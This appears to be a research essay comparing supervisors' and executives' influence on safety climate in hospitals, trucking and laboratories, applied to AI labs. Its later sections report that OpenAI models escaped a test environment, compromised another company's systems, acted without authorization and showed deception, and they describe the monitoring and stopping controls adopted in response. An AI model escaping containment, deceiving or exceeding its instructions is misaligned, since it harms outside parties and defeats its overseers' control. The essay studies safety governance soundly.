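Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, tried to change senior managers, supervisors and co-workers together. They compared employees who went through the program with a control group, using data on 520 people in five health care organizations. The two groups scored similarly on safety climate and safe behavior before the program, and participants scored higher than the control group afterward.

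Because everything changed at once, nobody can tell which part of the program worked. Participants gave better scores if they thought their own supervisor supported the program. That fits the idea that supervisors can help or spoil a program for the people under them, although participants who liked the program may have been generous both in their scores and in judging their supervisor's support.

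### Sending executives to the front line

Most experiments with executives have taken place in hospitals. In a typical WalkRound, an executive visits a ward, asks the staff what might harm a patient and promises to follow up. Supporters hope these visits will show staff that executives care about safety, and help executives learn about problems they would otherwise not hear about.

Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, randomly assigned 11 units of a Texas hospital to receive executive visits and 12 to carry on as usual. Six vice presidents and assistant vice presidents each visited units they supervised, once every four weeks for three visits. They met staff for 30 to 60 minutes and asked those present to tell two colleagues about the conversation. Some of these executives were probably middle managers by the definitions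 used for factories.

On a 100-point scale, nurses' average safety climate score rose from 76.8 to 78.3 in the visited units and fell from 79.0 to 77.9 in the others. The changes differ by about 2.6 points, but the two groups' scores after the visits did not differ significantly. Thomas and colleagues also detected no effect on other staff.

They nevertheless concluded that the visits improved the attitudes of nurses who took part. Those 85 nurses averaged 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the control units who had not attended a visit. But attendance was not random. The visits took place during the day, so night nurses mostly missed them, and nurses with a low opinion of management may have avoided them. Only the comparison between units was randomized, and it showed little difference.

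Bronkhorst and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such visits improve safety climate, but only the less reliable of its comparisons showed an improvement.

The visits involved only three meetings in three months, which may be too few to change a whole unit. Only about a third of the nurses who answered the later survey in the visited units said they had attended one. Before it repeated the survey, the hospital had acted on 8 of the 12 themes that staff raised, but most of the changes were small.

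### A larger trial with a worse result

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a more ambitious program over 18 months. They randomly chose 24 of 92 randomly selected U.S. hospitals to run the program and kept the other 68 as controls. Those who visited work areas included chief executives and the heads of operations, medicine and nursing. Four of them were each to spend half an hour to two hours observing work in the same area, such as an emergency department. They were then to meet with a larger group of staff, decide with the area's manager how to address the problems raised, and report back on any changes.

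Nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in 56 areas that ran the program and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 control areas. After adjusting for hospital size and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated that the program lowered the rating by 0.17 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.33.

The effect was small, and it was on nurses' opinion of safety. The hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, so the trial cannot show whether patients came to more harm. Nurses who had just spent an hour listing hazards might also have become more critical without the ward becoming any less safe. Some hospitals dropped out, and only 39% of the staff surveyed at the end replied. Even with these limits, the result counts against the program, because it was meant to improve nurses' view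 of safety and left it lower.

Tucker and Singer's explanation is that the visits raised hopes that the hospitals then disappointed. On average, each area identified 19 problems and acted on 11. A safety officer at one hospital said staff became more aware of problems and then resentful when nothing happened. In Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges*, Singer advises hospitals to do something else if they are not fully committed to the visits, because asking about problems and ignoring the answers can damage safety culture.

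### When the visits helped

At one of the hospitals with better results, an executive watched nurses prepare medication in a room too small for two people. Staff and managers agreed to move the work to a larger room. The nurses' rating in that area rose from 3.6 to 4.7, and one nurse said managers dealt with safety issues, even if not always in the way staff wanted.

An emergency department elsewhere had equally real problems, including long waits for laboratory results. But the manager spent the whole staff meeting getting people to rank the problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

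The statistical results support this. Nurses' ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones, which staff could fix within 30 days. Solving more of the most serious problems made no detectable difference. Ratings also improved more where a senior manager took personal responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Extra visits did not help, and each was associated with a slightly lower rating, although chance could explain that.

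Tucker and Singer overstate the size of these relationships. They report that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of easy problems (27 percentage points) was associated with a rating 1.0 point higher. But their coefficient of 1.00 is for a change from no easy problems to only easy problems, so the correct figure is 1.00 × 0.27, or 0.27. Likewise, the gain from a typical increase in senior managers' responsibility is 0.79 × 0.23, or about 0.18, rather than 0.79. The corrected figures are still about as large as the average harm from the program, so good follow-up might have been enough to cancel that harm.

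However, hospitals were not randomly assigned to follow up well or poorly, so those that did it well may have differed in other ways. A hospital with energetic managers, for example, may fix small problems quickly and also make other improvements. The result about easy problems comes from only 24 areas in eight hospitals. Staff may also notice a new lamp sooner than a change that prevents a rare disaster, so the popularity of easy repairs does not prove that they improve safety the most.

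Earlier studies of such visits had mixed results, according to Tucker and Singer. Seven hospitals began one program, but only two kept it up for three years, and those two reported a better safety climate. At a veterans' hospital, safety climate worsened in two units that received visits and stayed the same or improved in two that did not. Successful programs can easily attract more attention than those that hospitals abandon.

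If this carries over to AI labs, which is an inference, a chief executive who invites researchers to raise safety concerns should first make sure someone has the time and authority to act on them. A meeting that produces a long list of concerns but no changes could leave staff more doubtful than before.

### Easier to change, or more important?

The two sets of experiments suggest that supervisors are easier to change than executives. A few short sessions changed what workers heard every day, while 18 months of executive visits left nurses slightly less satisfied. But a program's result depends on both how far it changes a manager's apparent priorities and how much workers' behavior responds to that change.

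To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose safe behavior rises by 5 percentage points for each point workers add to their rating of their supervisor, and by 10 for each point they add to their rating of executives.

| | Change in the rating | Effect of each point | Gain in safe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for supervisors | 0.6 points | 5 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
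| Visits by executives | 0.1 points | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

A company that can fund only one program should choose supervisor feedback, which achieves three times as much as the executive program. Executives' priorities still matter, because a one-point change in them has twice the effect of a one-point change in supervisors' priorities.

The visits were also a limited test of executives, because they changed where a few senior people spent some of their time but not necessarily budgets, staffing, deadlines or the basis for managers' bonuses. The feedback, by contrast, directly addressed what supervisors do most, which is telling people what matters that day.

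Supervisors are also easier to study than executives. One plant can provide 26 supervisors working under the same policies, but it has only one chief executive. Tucker and Singer therefore needed dozens of hospitals, and the differences between hospitals made any effect harder to detect. They also measured nurses' opinions about improvement, while the factory researchers measured climate, behavior and hazards, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

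In the factory experiments, someone senior had agreed to let the researchers in and had usually told the supervisors so. The supervisors may have changed easily because executives already wanted them to. Nobody knows how the same feedback would work where executives were indifferent, and such companies are unlikely to volunteer for a study.

A better comparison would randomly divide workplaces into four sets and change supervisors in one, executives in another, both in a third and neither in the last. A Norwegian study of aluminum workers, *Effects of a training program to improve musculoskeletal health among industrial workers*, came fairly close to this design. Some shift groups attended a year of meetings with their supervisor, and others attended without theirs. A third kind of group consisted only of managers, and 721 workers served as controls. But the program aimed to prevent muscle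 and joint symptoms, so it did not test whose safety priorities workers follow.

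## Hospitals, research laboratories and people who work alone

Most comparisons of executives and supervisors come from workplaces where people do fairly repetitive work with a supervisor close by. An AI researcher may spend months on a problem nobody has solved, and may understand it better than the team lead. Hospital staff, academic scientists and long-haul truck drivers each share part of that situation. Studies of them help show whether supervisors still matter when work is varied, staff are experts or supervision is loose.

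### Two predictions about expert work

Zohar and Luria's theory implies that teams doing varied work should differ more from each other, because their supervisors have fewer set procedures to follow. Company and group climate did match less closely in the less formalized factory groups they studied, although their evidence on differences between groups was weak. They also mention a conflict between reliable performance and creativity or innovation, which is probably sharper in research than on a production line. A researcher who repeats every test has less time for new ideas, and a written procedure can't easily settle how many tests are enough.

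The opposite prediction is that experts do not need a manager to decide what matters when the rules leave gaps. A doctor has years of training in what to do when no rule fits, and a reputation among other doctors to protect. Someone who joined an organization because of its mission may have firm priorities before meeting their supervisor. If experts take their priorities from their peers, profession or mission, supervisors could have a lot of discretion and still have little influence.

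If supervisors settle the safety priorities that executives leave open, a survey should find that people's views of safety cluster by team. If those priorities come from professional training instead, people with the same training should have similar views wherever they work.

### Wards, departments and hospitals

*Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards* (Deilkås and Hofoss, 2010) measured this clustering at a 500-bed Norwegian university hospital, using answers from 1,306 clinical staff in 45 wards, clinics and laboratories across 10 departments. The table shows how much of the variation in answers lay at each level.

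| Subject of the questions | Between people in the same ward | Between wards in the same department | Between departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | 85.7% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Management of the unit | 79.4% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Management of the hospital | 93.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |

Staff in the same ward had more similar views of their unit's managers than of the hospital's. We would expect this if staff can tell the two apart, because everyone rated the same hospital management but staff in different units rated different managers. The department shares are imprecise because there were only 10 departments, and for both questions about management they could be due to chance.

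These figures do not support the prediction that varied work makes teams differ more. Wards and departments together account for about 14% of the variation in safety climate and 21% for unit management. The comparable figures for industrial work groups were 22% in the surveys by Beus and colleagues and either 17% or about 29% in Zohar and Luria's plants, depending on which of their published numbers is right.

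The comparison is rough, though. The questionnaires differed, and a ward had about 29 respondents, far more than a typical factory crew. Some hospital work, such as giving medication, also follows detailed procedures.

A ward may also be the wrong unit to study. Deilkås and Hofoss point out that a surgical department's most important work happens in the operating theater, while its wards care for patients before and after surgery. Operating teams at this hospital were temporary, so a ward average could hide large differences between them. By the same reasoning, a survey that grouped AI researchers by their official manager could miss a project team drawn from several parts of the company.

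Because Deilkås and Hofoss studied one hospital, they could not measure differences between hospitals. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, had data on 50,513 staff in 2,267 units of 331 U.S. hospitals. On average, the unit staff worked in accounted for 10% of the variation in their answers, and the hospital for 5%. They seem to have calculated the two shares separately. If so, the 10% includes the 5% from differences between hospitals, which leaves only about 5% for differences between units in the same hospital.

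The same survey asked staff how well hospital management and their supervisor supported patient safety. In units where staff rated either one highly, they also tended to give the unit a good overall safety grade, with correlations of 0.60 for hospital management and 0.57 for supervisors. The same people supplied the ratings and the grade, so these correlations only compare opinions. Neither rating was closely related to how many errors staff said they had reported in the past year (correlations of 0.11 and 0.02).

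The large individual share in the Norwegian hospital doesn't show whether staff follow their profession instead, because it combines differences between doctors and nurses with differences in shift, personal outlook and errors in filling out the form. Comparing workplaces that do the same job is a better check. *Ready for change?* compared 648 people in seven labor wards and suggests that such workplaces differ. The ward accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well staff thought their workplace learned from mistakes, and 43% of the variation in their ratings of staffing and work pace. Average ratings for staffing ranged from 2.50 to 4.24 across the wards.

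The wards therefore had different safety cultures even though they did the same kind of work. But the largest difference concerned staffing, which depends heavily on budgets set above the ward, so it is not good evidence for the influence of ward managers.

Managers can also use a strong professional mission as an excuse to leave safety to their staff. According to Deilkås and Hofoss, hospital managers often take patient safety for granted and leave it to caregivers, who are supposed to follow the maxim "first, do no harm". Executives at an AI lab could make the same mistake if they hired many people who worry about AI risks and assumed that those people would take care of safety.

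### Truck drivers and their dispatchers

Long-haul truck drivers work alone and get their assignments from a dispatcher, who is also their supervisor. In *Development and validation of safety climate scales for lone workers*, Huang, Zohar and colleagues (2013) wrote a questionnaire for these drivers with separate questions about the company and the dispatcher. The dispatcher questions covered topics such as delivery limits and disapproval of cell phone use. Questions written for trucking predicted safety better than general ones.

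*A mediation model linking dispatcher leadership and work ownership with safety climate* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of truck drivers at a large U.S. company where each dispatcher had about 40 drivers. Some drivers had never met their dispatcher. Dispatchers were on average about 12 years younger than the drivers and had never driven trucks, so they had little of the authority that comes from knowing the job.

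Drivers who got along better with their dispatcher rated safety climate higher. Each extra point on the relationship score went with 0.49 more points on climate. Drivers' sense of ownership, the feeling that the truck or the work was theirs, had a smaller separate association with climate of 0.14. But the researchers combined the company and dispatcher questions into one climate score, so these results cannot show which level mattered more. A driver who likes the dispatcher will also tend to agree that the dispatcher is strict about safety, which accounts for part of the link between the relationship and climate scores.

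Effects on the road were much smaller. Starting six months after the survey, the researchers collected half a year of data from on-board computers that recorded hard braking, a sign of a near miss. They found no direct relationship between climate and hard braking, only an indirect one. Drivers who rated climate highly reported safer driving, and drivers who reported safer driving braked hard less often. This indirect relationship amounts to roughly 4% fewer hard-braking events for each extra point of climate, with a margin of error that extends almost to zero.

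Zohar and colleagues suggest giving lone workers more autonomy and more meaningful tasks, rather than adding rules to make up for the distance. This suggestion follows from their result on ownership, but they did not test it by changing anyone's job. They treat each driver's view as psychological climate, because drivers with the same dispatcher barely know each other and have little chance to form a shared view.

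*Individual employee's perceptions of "Group-level Safety Climate"* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct comparison of the two levels, covering 8,095 drivers at eight companies. Drivers' ratings of top management and of their supervisor predicted safe driving equally well. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.78, so most drivers who rated one highly also rated the other highly. When a driver gave one a low rating, the rating of the other was more strongly related to safe driving.

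This suggests that a good supervisor matters most where top management is weak, and that good top management matters most where the supervisor is weak. The result could also come from the limits of the rating scale. In the 2014 study, drivers rated their own driving at 4.40 out of 5 on average. If drivers at the eight companies rated themselves as highly, those who thought well of only one of the two would have scored near the top, leaving little room for those who thought well of both to score higher.

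Lee, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Outcomes of Safety Climate in Trucking*, surveyed 481 drivers at one company twice, two years apart. Drivers' earlier ratings of top management predicted their later ratings of supervisors. Drivers who rated their supervisors higher also behaved more safely and lost fewer days to road injuries. Lee and colleagues conclude that top management influences drivers through supervisors, as in Zohar and Luria's factories. But like the tobacco plant survey, the study covered only one set of top managers, so it is stronger evidence that distant supervisors can still matter than that executives must work through them.

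### Principal investigators

The principal investigator of an academic laboratory, usually a professor, chooses the lab's research, raises much of its money and directs its students and junior scientists. The U.S. National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a report on university chemistry, compares this person to the owner of a small business who does not answer directly to a boss about safety. A university president can't give investigators orders the way a factory manager can with supervisors, and relies mostly on inspections and advice.

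Students have strong reasons to adopt their investigator's priorities, because they depend on the investigator for their education and funding. The National Research Council warns that this power imbalance can discourage students from reporting hazards, shortcuts and near misses. Universities often prioritize funding and publications when they promote investigators, and students graduate sooner if they produce results faster. One student summed this up as "time is thesis". In many chemistry laboratories, investigators reinforce the view that precautions waste time.

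Imke Schroeder and colleagues surveyed U.S. researchers for *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015). Among junior academic researchers whose principal investigator did not actively support safety, 72% had experienced or witnessed three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose investigator actively checked that work was safe. Researchers with involved investigators also wore protective equipment more often.

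Schroeder says that the relationship may not be causal. As with the firefighters, earlier injuries may have affected the ratings. Laboratory size could matter too, since an investigator with 30 people has less time to check on each person, and each person has more colleagues whose injuries they might witness. Schroeder also says that a laboratory supervisor who actively monitors safety can sometimes have the same good effect as a professor. If so, the benefit comes from having someone with authority pay attention, whatever their title.

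Investigators often aren't in the laboratory to see how safely people work. Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports on the international survey from which Schroeder and colleagues took their U.S. data. In that survey, 40% of supervised researchers said their supervisor did not regularly check how safely they worked. More than a third said people in their laboratory did experiments alone every day.

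*From Survey to Action* (2026) reports a survey of 245 people who work in laboratories at one U.S. university. By its figures, about 60% of the faculty members spent fewer than 10 hours a week in the laboratory, yet faculty were the most common source of laboratory-specific training. Of the people who answered the training question, 46% had received one-on-one training from faculty, 19% from a laboratory manager and 11% from co-workers. Faculty may therefore set expectations at the start and leave others to maintain them. The survey did not test whether people worked more safely when faculty were more involved.

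Co-workers probably do much to maintain safe habits in laboratories. According to the National Research Council, researchers usually learn the importance of working safely from others in the same laboratory. That fits the factory studies, in which much of managers' influence came through co-workers. But students leave every few years, so good habits can disappear with them.

These scientists were overconfident despite their expertise. *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that 86% of about 2,400 respondents to the international survey thought their laboratory was safe, but just under half had been injured at work. Schroeder and colleagues found that researchers in universities, government and industry all rated their work as less risky than their employers did. Experts who follow their own judgment instead of a manager's may therefore be less careful.

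Experts may also resist executives more than they resist a supervisor who shares their field. The National Research Council reports that researchers object to safety rules from people with no experience of their kind of research, and to rules meant to cover too many kinds at once. The University of California had to rework its draft laboratory safety policies after researchers reacted badly to them. Investigators have an advantage here because they are both the boss and a fellow expert.

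### University and company laboratories

Investigators are independent partly because of how universities work, rather than because of research itself. Industrial and government laboratories have a clear chain of command and fund research centrally. Companies can also fire people for safety violations. In the survey by Schroeder and colleagues, researchers in industry reported wearing lab coats and eye protection significantly more consistently than those in universities or government.

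Only 120 of the respondents worked in industry, and they may have faced different hazards or had better equipment. Goggles are also easy for executives to require, because one rule can cover almost every experiment. The comparison suggests that executives can standardize simple precautions even in research, but it doesn't show that they can standardize judgments about an unexpected result.

An AI lab is a company, so comparing its research managers to principal investigators is misleading in some ways. An investigator who loses an argument with the dean usually keeps the grant, but a research manager depends on the company for staff and computing power, and executives can cancel the project or replace the manager. The table lists features that many AI labs are likely to have and matches each to the setting it most resembles. The matches are inferences, and the features will vary from team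 to team.

| Feature of AI research | Closest setting | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Problems are new and few procedures cover them | Academic laboratories | Research managers have wide discretion |
| The manager is usually an expert in the same field | Academic laboratories | Staff take the manager's technical judgment seriously |
| Staff have standards and colleagues outside the team | Hospitals | Peers and profession compete with the manager |
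| The company provides the money and equipment | Industrial laboratories | Executives can overrule a research manager |
| Some people work remotely or on separate projects | Long-haul trucking | Views of safety may differ within one team |
| Some precautions are the same for everyone, such as limits on access to models | Factories | Executives can set and enforce them centrally |

The same researcher can be in several of these positions in one day. Logging in to a restricted system in the morning means following a company rule that leaves little room for interpretation. If a test of a new model gives a strange result in the afternoon, the researcher and the team lead may have to decide whether it is worth a week's investigation. A supervisor can influence that decision much more than how the researcher logs in.

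### When outsiders bear the harm

In a factory, truck or chemistry laboratory, the person who takes a shortcut is often the one who gets hurt. An AI model may instead harm members of the public months after its release, and it may be impossible to trace that harm to a particular test that a team skipped. This difference limits every comparison in the table.

Workers in physical danger have their own reason to resist a supervisor who rushes them. A machine operator who wants to avoid injury may insist on using the guard, whatever the supervisor thinks. An AI researcher who skips a test usually faces no such danger, so a manager's approval could have more influence. Researchers who care strongly about the public may still resist, but they have to be motivated by a sense of responsibility rather than self-preservation.

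Supervisors also have less personal reason to be careful when they don't know the people at risk. Zohar and colleagues cite research in which leaders of dangerous work were more committed to protecting the members they had better relationships with. In an AI lab, where the people at risk are strangers, the same loyalty could prompt a team lead to protect the team from a missed deadline or a canceled project instead.

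None of this shows whether executives or team leads would have more influence. Executives deal with regulators, courts and the press, so they may worry more than team leads about harm to outsiders. They also announce release dates and answer to investors.

Mistakes are harder to learn from when the harm they cause is delayed. A factory crew sees cuts and near misses, which researchers can compare with survey scores, but an AI lab might skip tests for years before anyone outside it is harmed.

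Hospitals are the closest of these settings because the harm falls mainly on patients. But staff usually see the patient, and often learn within hours or days that something went wrong. Even so, Sorra and Dyer could not check their survey scores against harm to patients, and in 2010 they knew of very little research that had done so.

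## What executives and research managers each decide in an AI lab

An AI lab's safety priorities show in a few recurring decisions, some made by senior executives and others by research managers. Executives divide computing power between teams, set launch dates and approve releases. Research managers have more say in what their teams work on each week, whether anyone looks into an odd test result, and what goes into a researcher's performance review.

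Published rules cover the executives' decisions much better than the team lead's. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which wrote at length about its internal controls in 2026 after its models repeatedly acted outside their limits. In the table, "documented" means a published source describes the arrangement at OpenAI, and "inferred" means it is a guess based on how companies usually divide such work.

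| Decision | Executives and other managers above the team | Team lead or research manager | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budgets | Divide computing power between teams and require some of it for monitoring | Divides the team's share between safety tests and other experiments | Monitoring documented, the rest inferred |
| Launch dates | Set, postpone or cancel them | Estimates how long the work will take | Cancellation documented, the rest inferred |
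| Release approval | Approve or refuse | Supplies and explains test results | Approval documented, the rest inferred |
| Team goals | Set goals for the company | Turns them into projects and deadlines | Inferred |
| Time for evaluations | Require certain tests before a model moves on | Decides how much time other tests get | Required tests documented, the rest inferred |
| Following up a worrying result | Set rules for automated alerts | Decides what to do about results that trigger no alert | Alerts documented, the rest inferred |
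| Performance reviews | Choose the criteria | Writes the review or contributes to it | Inferred |
| Promotion | Approve it | Recommends people | Inferred |

The two sets of decisions affect each other. Suppose a lab's executives schedule a launch for six weeks after training ends, and the required tests take four, leaving the team lead two weeks for everything else. One lead might spend them investigating a strange result and another making the model faster, and their teams would learn different things about safety. If training finishes ten days late and the launch date doesn't move, only four days are left, and the two leads will probably behave much alike. The executives have reduced the team leads' influence without giving any instruction about safety.

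### What the written rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but AI developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing those obligations on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's safety chapter covers systemic risk, roughly the risk that a very capable model causes large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the chapter's main commitments. Under Commitment 4, a developer decides whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead with a model's development, release or use. Under Commitment 8, the developer defines responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", gives appropriate resources to the people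 who hold them, and promotes a healthy risk culture.

The Code's detailed measures divide responsibility for systemic risk by rank. A board committee or similar body oversees the risk, and executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for managing it. Those executives assign narrower responsibilities to operational managers, such as the manager of a research area or a product. This comes close to a duty for team leads, although the manager of a whole research area would usually rank above a team lead. The measures on risk culture mention leaders who explain the safety rules to staff, open challenge to decisions, and anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

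OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its section on responsibility names companies rather than managers. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk.

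OpenAI's framework lists who may propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and "executive leadership". Team leads are not on the list, and the framework does not assign them any duty by name elsewhere. It also doesn't cover team goals, performance reviews or promotion. OpenAI expects to learn of incidents partly through "employee escalation", but a researcher who escalates a problem may still worry about how the team lead will react.

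The list separates the head of safety systems from executive leadership, so some of the people who make decisions above the team level may be middle managers by the definitions used for factories. A researcher could easily blame the chief executive for a decision one of these managers made, or blame the manager for a decision the chief executive made.

In the governance framework it published on May 28, OpenAI (2026) described its older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. A research manager outside the group can offer evidence and arguments but has no formal vote.

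### How complete the rules are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the highest overall score at only 34%, and the median was 18%.

Risk culture was one of six governance topics in the assessment, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median overall governance score was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so a lack of examples to follow does not fully explain the low scores.

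The labs differed most clearly in whether they described an executive with specific responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on this, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those that scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. If one executive is responsible for risk, a team lead who gets conflicting instructions about speed and safety has an obvious person to ask, but otherwise the question may go to whoever set the deadline.

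Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. When factory procedures had gaps, it was mostly supervisors who decided what to do, but a vague rule about pausing an entire company's training leaves the decision to executives.

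These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful lab with a thin document could score lower than a lab that ignores an impressive one. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments without judging how good they were. OpenAI has introduced many of its rules since that study. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives executives a reason to enforce what they have written but may also give them a reason to write less.

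Of the 12 companies' documents, OpenAI's show most clearly how decisions moved up from research managers in 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development as a common feature. OpenAI had to decide several times in 2026 whether to halt some of its work.

### Pausing the work

In July 2026, after a model escaped its test environment and compromised another company's systems, OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume.

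OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding the results developers want. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources toward safety.

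A research manager whose project was on hold could not restart it by judging it safe, so the manager's own caution or recklessness did not affect whether the run went ahead. The manager presumably still decided what the team did during the pause. One manager could have had the team write better tests, while another could have had it prepare the next run to start as soon as the pause ended.

When OpenAI moved work to its more secure systems, it gave priority to safety research and to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Staff could see this if a safety team's experiments restarted before another team's. The company also wrote that the security changes had caused great cost and delays to its research, so in this case it put safety ahead of speed. Some staff may still have concluded that executives were mainly responding to a very public failure.

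Executives also reserved part of the computing power for monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, although the figure varied a lot. At that rate, a team with 1,200 units of computing power could use 1,000 for its own runs and would need the other 200 for monitoring. The manager may resent the rule if monitoring takes a sixth of the team's computing budget, but may hardly notice if the company supplies the extra computing power centrally. Either way, the manager cannot skip the monitoring to fit in another experiment.

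### Who can stop a run

The August rules left some judgment with researchers. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Without such a rule, a research manager under deadline pressure could keep a run going until somebody proved it was dangerous, whereas under the rule uncertainty is enough to stop it. But people still decide whether the evidence for a false alarm is conclusive, and those from the research team may badly want the run to continue. Involving two other teams should make it harder for one manager to settle the matter by preference.

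An incident the following month suggests that the rule did not always work as written. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's account, that on September 20 the monitoring system detected a model's unauthorized behavior within 15 minutes. A person began to review it 3 minutes later, and the company stopped the job 2.5 hours after that.

If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response was far too slow. The reviewers may have hesitated, or they may have decided quickly and then struggled to shut the job down. The reason matters for safety climate because staff who saw colleagues hesitate would learn that a run is worth protecting, whereas a struggle with the controls would teach them only that the controls were poor.

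OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. This pause left research managers less discretion than the August one because it also covered evaluations. A manager who wanted to test one of those models for dangerous behavior would have had to wait.

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 explains that it works whether or not researchers have built a stopping function into their own programs, so stopping a job no longer depends on a busy team adding one. Because the 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop the job, faster controls would not have removed the delay in September if hesitation caused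 it.

Executives at other companies made different choices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A researcher at OpenAI could therefore have had work paused while someone doing similar work at Anthropic continued, whatever their team leads thought about safety.

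### Canceling a release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October release. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

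The company took the launch date and the final judgment of readiness away from research managers, so a manager who considered the faults minor could not release the model. But the decision depended on work done lower in the organization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes it to concerns that researchers had raised. Staff had to run the tests and report results likely to disappoint many colleagues, and their managers had to let them.

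Repairing the model also fell to research teams. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for future versions while it worked on the failings. The managers of that work presumably had much influence over whether their teams looked for the cause of the deception or only for a way to pass the tests next time.

The cancellation was expensive, so it is evidence of executives' priorities. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to suspect a publicity stunt, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns about models.

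Staff may draw different lessons from an executive decision to cancel a release, depending on how their team lead responds. If the lead thanks the researchers who found the problems and gives them interesting work afterward, the team will probably expect the next warning to be welcome. If the lead complains for a month about the lost launch, the team could learn to keep quiet. Executives can cancel a release in a day, but they have much less control over how each team talks about it.

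### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to each new stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

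At OpenAI, a research manager who thinks a model is ready for colleagues to try cannot give it to them until the company has tested it. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment. Once staff use it in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so a mistake could do much more damage. The company tests whether the model tries to get around safety limits, and replays records of earlier programming sessions to see how it tends to behave.

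Detailed reviews formalize which tests a team has to run, but they cannot fully determine how hard the team looks for problems. Suppose a required test produces 200 successful runs and 3 strange ones. The team lead could have somebody read all 3 closely, or could note that 98.5% went well and move on. Either way, the team would have completed the test, and a reviewer who sees only the summary might not be able to tell which the lead chose.

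Unplanned discoveries depend even more on whether people pay attention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for long periods. When the company gave it to a limited number of staff, their use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and gave users more control, then restored limited access. The company could make those decisions only because the failures had come to light, which is less likely when a team lead treats odd behavior as a nuisance.

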